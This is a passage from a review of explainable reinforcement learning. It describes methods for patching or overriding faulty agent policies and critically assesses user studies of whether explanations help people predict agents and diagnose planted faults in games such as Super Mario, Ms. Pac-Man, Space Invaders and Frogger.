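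People can also indicate what matters without removing anything. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents EXPAND, a method in which a person judges actions as good or bad and marks the relevant parts of the image during training. Every few episodes, the software collects and stores feedback on a run of the latest policy. In each training step, it updates the network's weights once from the ordinary reward data and once from the human feedback. It also uses the marks to create altered training images.

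With the brake light, for example, a trainer could mark the road and leave the dashboard unmarked. Training on copies in which only the dashboard differs would then teach the network that the light shouldn't affect its decision. Unlike a rule added afterwards, this changes the network itself, but it depends on the trainer marking the right things. Someone watching the original CoinRun levels could easily mark the coin and the wall together.

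### Patching decisions in Super Mario

Retraining can take hours, so some tools change only the decisions that went wrong. *Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes a system for a clone of Super Mario Bros. in which users request a repair through the same sentence template that is used for explanations. The template has blanks for the relevant features of the state, how safe the action is, the action itself and the goal. If the bot runs into an enemy, the user pauses the game, goes back a few frames and asks why it didn't jump. The user then fills in the blanks to describe the decision the bot should have made, such as jumping right to kill an enemy at a given distance.

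The software turns the edited sentence into a patch in about 5 to 30 seconds:

1. It creates a small training environment that matches the features the user chose.
2. It makes the user's goal the only source of reward.
3. The bot takes the suggested action for the first few steps. After that, it follows its old policy most of the time and acts at random with a probability that starts at 20% and rises by 5 percentage points after each failure.
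4. Once the bot has reached the goal three times, the software computes a new policy from this experience.
5. The new policy replaces the old one in every state that matches the chosen features.

In a study, 12 of 13 people without expertise in reinforcement learning used the system to get the bot through a level designed to make it fail. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also tried to repair the same three faults by changing the reward and training eight new bots, which took three to seven hours. Two of the new bots still had all three faults. The other six still had one, running into enemies when there were coins overhead. The researchers think this fault came from the bot's inaccurate model of the game and the other two from the reward, but say they need a better way to establish the causes. A patch can work even when the cause is unknown, because it replaces the bot's decision directly.

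In the last step, a patch can also make the bot's behaviour worse. The bot describes each state with 17 variables. If the user specifies only the enemy's horizontal and vertical distance, the other 15 allow about 1.26 million combinations of values. Many of these can't occur, but some place Mario beside a cliff, where the bot may never have practised the new behaviour. Two patches with conflicting goals can also overlap, which Arzate Cruz and Igarashi warn may cause unwanted behaviour. They suggest letting the user choose whether a patch applies everywhere or only in one place.

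The method also relies on a policy that assigns an action to each of a limited number of discrete states, so the software can change the actions for some states without affecting the rest. In a neural network, the same weights affect the action in many states, so training on a few states can change the actions in others. Even in the Mario system, some users couldn't make all the changes they wanted because the bot's 17 variables couldn't represent them.

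### Overriding a network with rules

A practitioner can correct a policy's actions as it runs, without changing the network. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called LEGIBLE, which assumes that a policy may have learned the right behaviour in one situation but not in a similar one.

The software records 600 episodes and looks for simple rules that describe what the policy does or avoids. It keeps rules that are at least 90% accurate and apply at least 1% of the time. In Pac-Man, one such rule is not to go north if there is a wall to the north and no food in that direction. The practitioner supplies the symmetries of the environment, here rotations by 90 degrees, and the software creates the same rule for the other three directions.

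The software then runs the policy with each set of related rules. If exactly one rule prescribes an action, the software forces it. Otherwise, it blocks any actions the rules forbid and takes the remaining action that the network rates highest. A set that significantly raises the score reveals a weakness, because the policy had not learned to apply its own rule in all the related situations. In the Pac-Man example, the policies had learned, for some directions, only narrower versions of the wall rule. Finally, the software combines the helpful sets, keeping each one only if it raises the score further.

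| Environment | Original policy | Trained twice as long | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, fast version | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 |
| Motorway | 41.7 | 68.9 | 110.4 |
| Roundabout | 361.0 | 499.0 | 777.2 |
| Merging | 23.8 | 25.6 | 28.7 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Pac-Man, full size without capsules | 784.8 | 796.4 | 1,194.8 |

Tappler and colleagues report an improvement of up to 273% without retraining, with the largest gain on the fast motorway. The average scores in the table imply a gain of about 303% there, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Either figure is much larger than the gains elsewhere, which were about 10% at the intersection and between 20% and 52% in the six Pac-Man levels.

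It is less clear how much of the gain on the motorway comes from diagnosing the policy correctly. The researchers also tested random rules of similar length and number, which seldom helped in Pac-Man. On the fast motorway, however, 20% of the random sets improved the score, compared with 12% of the sets based on symmetry. Random rules also came out ahead on the ordinary motorway and in merging. If many arbitrary restrictions help a policy, the policy may have a general flaw that has little to do with symmetry. Testing a policy guided by the best random rules would have helped to settle this, but the final comparison doesn't include one.

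The selection procedure tests about 100 rule sets at a significance threshold of 5%, so a few useless sets may pass by luck, and a practitioner should score the final combination on fresh episodes. A symmetry may also be wrong. LEGIBLE extends rules about moving into the left lane to cover the right lane, but on many real motorways drivers are allowed to overtake on only one side. Testing would reveal this mistake only if the score penalised overtaking on the wrong side.

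The rules work well as temporary repairs because they are easy to read and remove. But the network keeps its original weights, so the fault returns whenever the rules are switched off or don't apply. If someone retrains the policy, the old rules may block actions that have become sensible.

### Editing a causal graph

In both the Mario system and LEGIBLE, a person can change the agent's behaviour by working with something readable, because the result directly controls the agent's actions. A causal graph learned from recordings doesn't control the agent, so deleting an arrow from a CausalXRL graph leaves the policy network's weights unchanged.

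As future work, Zhang and colleagues propose letting experts edit the graph and simulate the resulting policy changes. They believe this would turn explanations into tools for controlling an agent. Building it would require specifying how an edit to the graph changes the policy, which the graph alone doesn't determine.

An expert who deletes the arrow from blue Barracks to blue Lights may want the agent to stop training Lights, or to train them at a rate that doesn't depend on how many Barracks it has. The game's rules limit the second option, because Barracks produce the Lights. If the expert deletes the arrow from red Barracks to red Heavies, they are asking for a change in the opponent, which the agent can influence only indirectly. An editor would need to distinguish arrows that the agent's choices can change from those that the game or the opponent imposes.

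It would also need to turn the request into one of the ordinary repairs. For example, it could discourage Lights by penalising them in the reward and retraining, or by blocking the action that produces them. Simulating the edit within the graph would be faster, but would predict only how the surrogate behaves. The actual agent might respond to the penalty by training more Workers, or by building no Barracks.

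The only way to check an edit is to run the changed policy and learn a new graph from the new recordings. If the arrow the edit was meant to remove is still there, the edit didn't take effect. If the arrow is gone but the agent loses more games, the edit took effect but didn't repair the policy.

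## Whether explanations help people predict an agent

Practitioners choose a repair based on what they expect the agent to do, so one test of an explanation is whether it makes their expectations more accurate. Researchers show people the explanation, present a new situation and ask what the agent will do. They can check the answers by running the policy, which is useful because there is rarely an agreed correct explanation to compare with.

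Asking people how satisfied they are with an explanation, or how much they trust the agent, is easier than testing whether they can predict what it will do. Gyevnar and Towers argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that such ratings measure people's opinions, not whether the explanation is useful in practice. For example, someone who concludes from a saliency map that the CoinRun agent is trying to reach the coin may rate the map highly, but will predict the wrong move when the coin is somewhere else. Ratings can also depend on how a question is worded and who answers it. Gyevnar and Towers still recommend collecting ratings alongside an objective test, because people who are confidently wrong may be worse off than people with no explanation.

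### What researchers can measure

Gyevnar and Towers describe five objective measures for debugging. The table applies them to the data centre's cooling agent.

| Measure | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Will the agent raise the fan power, lower it or leave it alone? | Often easy to guess, and of little value for long runs |
| Goal | Is the agent saving electricity or keeping the racks as cold as possible? | Requires a separately trained agent for each goal |
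| Sub-goal | Is the agent cooling the racks ahead of the afternoon heat? | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual | Which thermometer reading would make the agent lower the fan power? | Finding the smallest sufficient change takes a lot of computation |
| Time taken | How long does a person need to answer? | Very noisy |

Guessing can make a useless explanation look good. If the cooling agent leaves the fans alone at 90% of steps, someone who always predicts this will be right 90% of the time. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend that every study include a condition in which participants see no explanation.

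The choice of measure also limits which explanations researchers can test. An explanation that mentions the agent's next action reveals the answer to a question about that action, and a counterfactual explanation usually does the same for a counterfactual question. Both kinds of explanation could still be useful to practitioners.

### "Why" and "why not" in StarCraft II

Madumal and colleagues tested their action influence model on 120 participants, recruited online and divided evenly among four conditions. One group only watched clips of the agent playing StarCraft II. A second also received short statements about which variable an action was likely to increase. The other two received causal explanations based on the expert's graph, one in an abstract version and the other in a detailed version that included the agent's low-level actions.

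Participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions. They then watched five 15-second clips. Those in the groups with explanations could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action, and each answer came as text with the relevant part of the graph. Finally, participants watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. In four of these, the agent's behaviour followed a causal chain from the earlier clips, while the other four required participants to combine chains from different clips.

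A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one and a wrong prediction earned none, so a participant who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16. Madumal and colleagues also rescored the answers with no credit for "I don't know", so that the averages reflected only correct predictions. The averages hardly changed, which means participants rarely chose "I don't know".

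| Condition | Average score out of 16 | Correct predictions out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract causal explanation | 10.90 | 5.5 |
| Detailed causal explanation | 10.20 | 5.1 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | 4.5 |
| No explanation | 8.53 | 4.2 |

People seem to have chosen between two actions and "I don't know". If so, guessing would give four correct predictions, and people without an explanation did little better. The abstract causal explanations added about 1.2 correct predictions. They were significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than the relevant variables (p = 0.034). The detailed version was not significantly better than either. People did slightly worse on the four tasks that required combining chains.

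Madumal and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of questions asked and the score among participants with the abstract explanations. This is a weak test of whether interaction helps, because participants chose how much to ask, and those who were most confused may have asked the most.

Participants rated the abstract causal explanations significantly higher than the relevant variables for completeness, detail and satisfaction, but not for how well they understood the agent. Compared with no explanation, only the rating for detail was significantly higher. None of the four trust ratings differed significantly between conditions. Ratings of understanding alone would therefore not have revealed the improvement in participants' predictions.

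The software doesn't use the policy network to derive its answers, so participants may have learned what any sensible player would do rather than what this particular agent would do. That is enough to predict a competent agent, but someone relying on it would also expect a faulty agent to play sensibly.

### Reward bars, saliency maps and motorway clips

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tests two kinds of explanation, saliency maps and reward decomposition, separately and together. Reward decomposition splits the reward an agent expects from each action into named parts and draws each part as a bar. For a car, one bar might show the reward expected for speed and another for safety.

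The 124 participants saw the bars, the maps, both or neither, and were scored on their mental model of the agent, or how well they understood the way it works. Those who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Participants who saw the bars, with or without the maps, also scored significantly higher than those who did not. Participants who saw the maps, with or without the bars, scored somewhat higher than those who did not, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.086). These results do not establish that bars are better than maps, since neither comparison tests one against the other.

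Reward decomposition also seems to work well with clips of alternative actions. In their COViz studies, Amitai and colleagues asked people to work out a simulated driver's preferences, and combining the two significantly improved performance. They complement each other because a clip shows where an action leads, while the bars show which part of the reward the agent expects from it. Like other displays of the agent's own estimates, the bars can mislead a practitioner if those estimates are wrong.

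### PolicyExplainer and the trouble with ratings

In the PolicyExplainer study, Mishra and colleagues compared their coloured bands with written rules produced by an earlier method. Ten computer science students used both versions to study an agent that drives a taxi on a small grid. They read three explanations for each of the "why", "why not" and "when" questions, and told the experimenter when they thought they had understood. The study did not test whether they could predict the agent's actions, so it cannot show whether either version helped them do so.

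All ten participants preferred the visual version. They all rated it 6 or 7 out of 7 for ease of understanding, increasing their trust in the agent and ease of mental processing. The written version scored significantly lower on all three. Participants spent an average of 40 seconds on a visual "why" explanation and 98 seconds on a written one, but the times are hard to compare because several people gave up on the text.

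Nobody checked whether the participants had understood correctly. Someone who quickly and confidently misread a band would have improved both the average time and the average rating. The two versions also differed in content, since the written answers listed every condition that applied and PolicyExplainer shows at most three rules. Participants may therefore have preferred the shorter answers rather than the pictures. The number who gave up does suggest that long lists of written conditions are a poor way to explain a policy, however much people would have learned from them.

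### When the explanation contains the answer

Predicting several agents is harder because each may act without knowing what the others are doing. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) considers a team of search-and-rescue robots, each with its own policy and a view of only nearby squares. The robots share no clock, so the order of some tasks varies or remains unknown. The explanation software therefore separates what must happen from what may happen. For example, it might report that robots 2 and 4 can complete task C only after task A, and that task B may also have to come first.

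No existing method covered this situation, so the researchers adapted single-agent methods, applied them to each robot, and displayed or merged the results. There was no condition without an explanation.

In the first study, 20 people used each kind of summary to answer six questions, such as whether one task always had to come before another. They got 4.25 right on average with the new summaries and 3.1 with the adapted ones, a significant difference. Participants learned their scores before rating the summaries, but rated the new ones significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness.

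A second study tested answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions on 21 people. The new explanations led to significantly more correct answers for all three, with very large effects, and to higher ratings on all seven qualities. A sample question suggests why the effects were so large. The explanation lists two tasks that the robots will complete after checking the stairs and adds that they may also fight the fire. The participant must then select all the tasks that could come after checking the stairs. The explanation already gives the answer, so the question tests reading. The adapted explanations list only the definite tasks, so someone could read one correctly and still leave out fighting the fire.

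The "why not" questions come closer to testing prediction. In the published example, participants read that a robot could not rescue a victim until the obstacle was gone, then looked at a second map and judged whether the robot would succeed there. They still only had to apply a stated rule, but in a new situation.

These studies suggest that people do better when an explanation includes uncertainty that matters to the question. But the studies used small examples, with four robots and four tasks in the "when" questions. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the software's "when" explanation contained 153 uncertain conditions and no definite ones. People probably couldn't use such an explanation to predict what the robots would do.

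### Eight strategy-game experts

Zhang and colleagues evaluated CausalXRL with eight people who had played real-time strategy games for more than seven years and for over 1,000 hours on average. After a lesson on MicroRTS and causality, all eight passed a short quiz at the first attempt. They then answered multiple-choice questions about how games would continue. Their answers were right in 8 out of 8 cases with the local causal model, compared with 4 out of 8 in the control condition.

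Each person took part in both conditions but answered different questions in each. In the control condition, they could look back at earlier states of the game and inspect SHAP values, which divide a model's prediction among the features that contributed to it. With the causal model, they could not look back. Looking back might have helped people by revealing a trend, or distracted them with irrelevant detail, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference in results came from the graph.

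Zhang and colleagues say that they did not design the study for a statistically powered comparison, and a simple calculation shows why this caution is warranted. Suppose each expert answered one question in each condition, which would fit the totals, although neither the paper nor its appendix states the number. Four experts would then have been right in both conditions and reveal nothing about which was better. The other four would have been right only with the causal model. If the two conditions were equally good, each of these four would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the probability of all four going the same way, in either direction, would be

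p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

A result like this would occur by chance about one time in eight. If people answered several questions each, the calculation would be different.

The two sample questions also closely resemble the graph. One asks how the agent plans to counter an enemy that is building Heavies, with eight options such as building a Barracks and then more Ranged units. An expert who sees arrows from blue Barracks to blue Ranged units and from there to red Heavies can turn the chain into an answer almost word for word. The other asks which of six unit types would be affected first if the enemy had more Heavies, which an expert could answer by following an arrow. Guessing would succeed about 13% and 17% of the time on these questions, so even the control condition's 50% suggests that the experts already knew a lot.

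Experts can reasonably follow the graph, and if the game then continued as the graph implied, the graph was right in those cases. But if the researchers favored states where the graph's prediction came true, the score would show that experts can read the graph but not how often they can rely on it. A random sample of states, including some where the graph is wrong, would test both.

The experts rated the local models 4.63 out of 5 for helping them understand the agents and 4.75 for being consistent with the agents' strategies. Their lowest rating, 4.00, was for being able to anticipate the agents' next moves, even though all their predictions with the local model were correct.

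### Identifying an agent's goal

A much larger study had less encouraging results. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. One agent earned reward for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make vulnerable, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost reward for every step it survived, so it learned to lose lives quickly.

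The researchers showed 100 people a game state with an explanation of one agent's decision and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation and rated their confidence in each answer. Average accuracy was 34.9%, compared with 25% for guessing.

| Explanation | Goal correct | Rated understanding, out of 5 | Confident answers | Correct when confident |
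|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent from a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 | 68% | 57% |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 | 45% | 37% |
| Next action, described in words | 28.7% | 3.50 | 55% | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 | 47% | 24% |

People's ratings would have been a poor guide to choosing among these explanations. They said they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but the video was nearly twice as effective. They rated the forecast of rewards lowest, though it came second in accuracy. With the saliency map, they were confident in almost half of their answers, but those answers were no more accurate than guessing.

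The saliency map misled participants. Whichever goal an agent had, they most often chose a wrong one. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen a network relies on for a given goal may differ from the parts people expect to matter. If so, a sensible reading of the map would lead to the wrong conclusion.

The reward forecast was less useful than its average accuracy implies. Participants correctly identified 50.5% of the time the agent whose goal was to lose lives, but its forecast was the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals, accuracy averaged about 30%, which is close to guessing.

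Participants who saw the description of the next action would score perfectly on the simplest measure in Gyevnar and Towers's list, because they knew exactly what the agent would do next. They still could hardly tell what it was trying to achieve. At any one moment, an agent heading left could be after a dot, chasing a ghost or running away from one. A tool that helps people predict the next action may therefore do little to help them recognise a wrong goal.

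The agent that tried to lose lives is the closest of the four to a real fault, since a sign error in the reward could produce it. Even with the video, participants recognised its goal in only 45% of answers. In the rest, they thought it had a sensible goal, most often eating energy pills and ghosts or staying alive. A practitioner's task would be harder in one respect, because they would not have a short list of goals that included the right one.

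The best explanation in this study was a recording of behaviour and contained no causal analysis. The study had no condition in which people just watched the agent continue from the state in question, so it doesn't show whether any of the explanations improves on that. Practitioners can usually watch their agent as much as they like, so a tool is only worth using if it adds something to what they learn by watching.

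The study may also underestimate how much the explanations could help trained users. The median participant took 14 minutes to complete the introduction and all 16 questions. Some said they found the task or the explanations confusing, and Towers and colleagues regret not including attention checks throughout. The CausalXRL experts, by contrast, worked with an experimenter who could clear up misunderstandings. But Towers and colleagues report that two earlier studies, including the one on GANterfactual-RL, also found that people performed poorly while feeling confident.

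### From prediction to diagnosis

Being able to predict an agent helps with debugging because someone with accurate expectations will notice when a new version of the policy behaves differently, and may foresee situations in which it will fail. Madumal and colleagues provide the best evidence that causal explanations can improve these predictions, though the gain was modest and the agent was not known to have a fault.

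A person can predict an agent's actions correctly and still be wrong about their cause. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is always at the right end, so someone who thinks the agent heads for the coin would score as highly as someone who thinks it just runs to the right. To show that one of them is wrong, the test would have to include a level with the coin somewhere else.

Researchers could build such tests by choosing situations in which rival diagnoses lead to different predictions. On the treasure grid, for example, they could ask people what the agent will do once the large treasure is a step closer. People who suspect a low discount factor should give a different answer from people who suspect clipped rewards. This is close to the counterfactual measure, and it would test the kind of understanding needed to repair the agent.

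A person could get a perfect score on a test like that and still miss a fault. For example, a practitioner could predict everything the cooling agent does without suspecting a problem with its thermometer. Someone who notices a column of zeros in the reward log, on the other hand, has found a serious fault but may not be able to predict any of the agent's actions. To learn whether an explanation helps with diagnosis, researchers have to give people a faulty agent and ask them to find the fault.

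## Whether explanations help people find and repair faults

Studies that give people a faulty agent can measure whether they notice that something is wrong, identify the cause, and improve the agent's performance. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. One practitioner may notice that the cooling agent wastes electricity without suspecting the thermometer. Another may fix the fault by recalibrating every sensor in the building, without learning which one was wrong. A third may correctly identify the thermometer as the cause but be unable to replace it.

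### Noticing which agent is faulty

Olson and colleagues created the Space Invaders agent that cannot see its own cannon by masking the cannon on the screen during training. They chose this fault after finding that others were too easy to spot. When they hid half the screen, the agent played only in the other half, and when they hid the bullets, it sheltered under the barriers for most of the game. The agent that couldn't see its cannon had almost the same average score as a normal agent.

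Sixty people without machine learning expertise played the game for five minutes and watched each agent play one full game. They then said which agent was malfunctioning, or that they couldn't tell. They also guessed whether the faulty agent was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers.

They then examined ten screenshots from each agent's game. Each screenshot appeared beside a second picture in which the agent took a different action, with the differences highlighted. Participants ticked the objects they thought the agent was paying attention to. The software showed them a chart of their ticks for each agent, and they answered the original questions again.

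Half the participants saw a generated counterfactual state as the second picture, and the others saw a real frame from earlier games, chosen because the policy network represented it similarly.

| Answer | Generated states: before | Generated states: after | Real frames: before | Real frames: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the faulty agent | 57% | 90% | 63% | 47% |
| Chose the normal agent | 33% | 7% | 30% | 30% |
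| Couldn't tell | 10% | 3% | 7% | 23% |
| Named the hidden object | 0% | 60% | 0% | 17% |

The same 30 people improved from 57% to 90%, so the rise is not a difference between people with and without explanations. Practice alone probably doesn't account for it, because the people who saw real frames practiced just as much and did not improve. If the two kinds of picture were equally useful, a final gap as large as the one between 90% and 47% would occur in fewer than one in a thousand studies.

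The paper also claims in one place that the real frames significantly improved people's ability to pick the faulty agent, but its own figures contradict this. The reported p-value matches a test for any change in the pattern of answers, and the main change was that more people couldn't tell which agent was faulty. The real frames often differed from the original screenshot in many ways at once, which several participants found confusing.

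A group that answered twice without seeing any pictures would have provided a more direct test. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) included a similar comparison, randomly assigning 70 non-experts to identify the causes of an agent's failures with or without explanations.

Participants in the Space Invaders study had an easier task than most practitioners. They knew that exactly one agent was faulty and had a normal one for comparison, so the study can't show how often the pictures would lead people to suspect an agent when none is faulty. Olson and colleagues also chose a generator setting for the flawed agent so that its pictures would show visible changes. A practitioner wouldn't know which agent needed that setting.

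### Judging an agent from selected clips

*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) shows that false alarms matter when people judge an agent from a few clips. Its evidence comes from three agents trained to play Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and then jump across a river on floating logs.

One agent played well and reached level 4.6 on average. Another had a fault planted in its observations that let it see cars from too far away. This made it so cautious that it lost 70% of its lives by running out of moves. The third had a fault planted in its reward. Its penalty for falling into the river was 10,000 points, compared with 200 for the others, and it never crossed the river.

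The researchers recruited 82 people online and analysed answers from 77. Each person saw six of 11 kinds of summary, with clips of all three agents side by side, and believed the players were human. They rated whether each player could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. The researchers compared the pattern of ratings across the three agents with the agents' performance in 2,000 test games. In the table, 0 means the patterns matched and 1 means they differed as much as possible.

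| Situations in the clips | Ability to reach advanced levels | Need for help |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One clip of each of six types | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence from a difficult to a favourable situation | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Clips of frequent situations gave people an accurate idea of which agents could reach advanced levels but misled them about which ones needed help. Clips of rare situations did the opposite. Mixing the two helped people judge both accurately, but including every type of clip led to poor judgements and the lowest confidence. When the clips showed only moments with a low expected return or uncertainty about which action to take, people underestimated the best agent. A practitioner who watches only such moments could mistake a sound policy for a faulty one.

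Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that none of the summaries conveyed the limitations of the agent that avoided water. Participants thought it needed practice everywhere, although its main difficulty was jumping onto the logs. However, the researchers scored these answers against the places where the agent died. The agent never died in the river because it never entered the water, so a participant who correctly said that it needed practice there would have been marked wrong.

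The other measure for this agent is also uninformative. It compares the spread of two sets of values as well as their averages, and this agent reached only level 1 and lost all three lives in every game, so these results did not vary. Any realistic spread of ratings would therefore have scored as almost completely wrong. The same problem can arise when a practitioner tries to locate a fault by counting an agent's failures, because an agent that avoids a task leaves no failed attempts to count.

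The study had no group that judged the agents without a summary, and participants weren't asked what caused each agent's problems. So it shows that the choice of clips changes people's judgements, but not whether summaries help people find faults.

### Naming the hidden object

In the Space Invaders study, nobody identified the ship as the hidden object after watching the videos. If the 60 participants had guessed at random, about seven or eight would have picked both the right agent and the right object. People seem to have been looking for the wrong kind of fault. Perhaps they found it hard to imagine that an agent could play well without seeing its own ship.

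Of the 30 people who examined the generated states, 18 named the ship. Only five of the 30 who saw real frames did, hardly more than guessing would produce. The generated states for the flawed agent never moved the ship, so participants could notice that the highlights never included it. At least one of the real frames showed the ship in a different place, which hid this clue.

This is the clearest evidence that an explanation can help people identify a fault they can't see by watching the agent. But nine of the 27 people who picked the faulty agent still didn't identify what was wrong with it, even though the answer was on a list of four objects, which a practitioner wouldn't have.

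The clue would also be less reliable for someone who didn't already know the answer, because the generator can reproduce small objects poorly. Olson and colleagues report that some are missing from its pictures altogether.

### Finding what triggers a collision

In ASQ-IT's second study, Amitai and colleagues gave participants more control over their investigation. The participants were 13 graduate students who had taken at least one course in artificial intelligence or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT to request particular clips, while the other five browsed 40 clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS. A researcher sat with each person for about 45 minutes and asked them to think aloud.

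The faulty agent combined two policies. The first drove a simulated car normally until a particular event occurred, and then the second took over. In a preliminary task, participants had to pick that event from four options, and all eight ASQ-IT users chose correctly. The HIGHLIGHTS users said they based their answers mainly on which option they had seen most often.

In the main task, participants watched two clips of a different car, which tried to hit other vehicles once it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. They knew it was trying to cause collisions and had to suggest what triggered this. They then tested their ideas with ASQ-IT or HIGHLIGHTS and gave a final answer.

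An unrelated answer scored 0, a partly correct one scored 1 and the exact trigger scored 3. Participants could initially score 2 by listing the exact trigger among several possibilities, but not at the end, when they had to choose a single answer.

| | ASQ-IT, 8 people | HIGHLIGHTS, 5 people |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for first ideas | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score for final answer | 1.88 | 1.4 |
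| Exact trigger among first ideas | 2 people | 4 people |
| Exact trigger as final answer | 4 people | 1 person |
| Average number of clips watched while testing | 30 | 47 |

These results favour ASQ-IT, but they are weak evidence. If both tools were equally effective, ASQ-IT would lead by at least this much in exact final answers about 32% of the time by chance. A study would need about 39 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 50% and 20%.

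The HIGHLIGHTS users also started with better ideas, so they had less room to improve. The change in the scale makes the comparison less certain too. Three HIGHLIGHTS users initially scored 2, and when they had to settle on one answer, one rose to 3 and two fell to 1. If one of those two had chosen the exact trigger, the group's final average would have been 1.8, almost the same as ASQ-IT's.

How participants reached their answers is more informative than the averages. One ASQ-IT user noticed that the car was above another vehicle in both example clips and that both incidents happened in lane 2. The user searched for both conditions together, then for the car above another vehicle in any lane, and later tested whether being in lane 2 was enough by itself. These searches ruled out the other possibilities and led the user to the exact trigger.

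HIGHLIGHTS users could run the same test only if a suitable clip happened to appear. Three of the five abandoned the exact trigger for a more general answer that was only partly right. One complained that even 100 more videos of the same behaviour wouldn't help, because the user needed evidence that could refute an idea. HIGHLIGHTS also tended to select moments close to crashes, and its clips did not always include the trigger.

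The planted fault suited ASQ-IT particularly well because users could describe the trigger exactly with two options from its menus. Some participants first suspected speed, which the motorway menus did not include. If speed had been the trigger, users could have had much less success searching for it.

A practitioner who knows the trigger knows when the car causes collisions, but not why. With a real policy, they would still have to find the underlying fault, such as a reward that encouraged collisions or training that omitted the triggering situation. In this study, the car caused collisions because the researchers had programmed the agent to switch policies.

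### Giving people a procedure

The ASQ-IT users benefited when they looked for evidence against their own ideas. After-action review for AI (AAR/AI) makes people do this systematically. It adapts a military procedure for working out what happened on a mission and why. People answer a set of questions as they review an agent's decisions. According to Rachum and colleagues, Dodge and colleagues presented AAR/AI in 2021 as a way to assess an agent by trying to falsify ideas about it.

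Oregon State University reports that people who initially used an explanation interface in their own way had very uneven success. In a later study, those who followed an after-action review found far more faults and did so more consistently. The university's account gives no figures. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) suggests, as a hypothesis, that the procedure worked partly because labelling what they found encouraged participants to think beyond individual examples of a fault.

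This work tests the benefit of adding a review procedure. It does not isolate the benefit of the explanations, which would require a group that followed the same procedure without explanations. The participants knew the game or task but did not necessarily develop agents. Even so, a list of questions is easy to add to any debugging tool, and a practitioner could use it with ordinary replays.

LangXRL, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets users edit information about the agent's past and see how its behaviour would change. Rachum and colleagues report that it helped people more than static text did, both in identifying abnormal behaviour and in acting on what they had learned, but that users often didn't know which information to edit first.

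Developers of an agent may be better at choosing where to look. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), a team of AI experts and developers inspected an agent that builds a tree of possible future moves before each decision. They checked individual steps in the tree against common sense and their knowledge of the task. For example, an expert might notice that the agent expects a destroyed building to reappear a few moves later.

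In the case study, experts could identify flaws this way, even though the trees could be large and complex. The study is one of the few with participants who resemble practitioners, but it has no comparison group, so it can't show how many flaws the experts would have found by watching games or reading logs. The approach also requires an agent that plans by searching through future moves. Many policies choose an action directly, so there is no tree to inspect.

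### Repairing the Mario bot

The Super Mario study by Arzate Cruz and Igarashi tested whether people could improve an agent's performance. The researchers trained a bot on the game's first level, then built a new level with situations it had not encountered. The bot failed at three points: it ran into an enemy beneath some coins, hit a platform while trying to jump on another enemy, and jumped in circles near a trapped one. The researchers designed the level to expose these faults but did not insert them into the bot.

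The 13 participants were students and staff without expertise in reinforcement learning, although eight had a background in computer science. They asked the bot questions, edited its explanations to create the patches described earlier, and reran it. The researchers encouraged them to change the bot's style of play as well as repair the three faults. Participants spent 30 to 190 minutes using the system, including an average of about 25 minutes on the three faults.

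Twelve people got the bot through the level, and the other couldn't stop it from jumping in circles. Only eight managed to make every change they wanted. Finishing the level directly measures repair, but the study doesn't report testing the patched bots on other levels, so it can't show whether a patch that helped at one point made the bot worse elsewhere.

The larger problem is that every participant had explanations. When Mario runs into an enemy, someone can see what went wrong and use the menus to suggest a jump without any explanation of why the bot kept running. A comparison group with the patching tool but no explanations would have shown how much the explanations contributed.

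The researchers also tried to repair the bot by changing its reward and retraining it, which takes hours. Comparing these attempts with patching doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations, because both the people and the method of repair were different. A practitioner could reasonably conclude that the system makes quick repairs possible, but not that its explanations are responsible.

Some explanations contained clues about the faults. The software explained that Mario ran towards the enemy beneath the coins because the bot had rated running as certain to be safe. This rating came from the bot's learned model of the game, which the researchers later blamed for the fault. But the enemy was still some distance away then, and the study didn't ask participants to name the cause, so it is unclear whether anyone used the clue.

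Participants' comments also suggest which kinds of question help with repairs. Nine of the 13 preferred to ask only why the bot had not taken a particular action, because they could compare its choice with what they thought it should have done. The most popular part of the answer was the change to the situation that would have made the bot follow their suggestion. Many participants stressed that they first had to find the exact frame where the bad behaviour began. A tool that helps people find this frame might be as useful as one that explains the decision made there.

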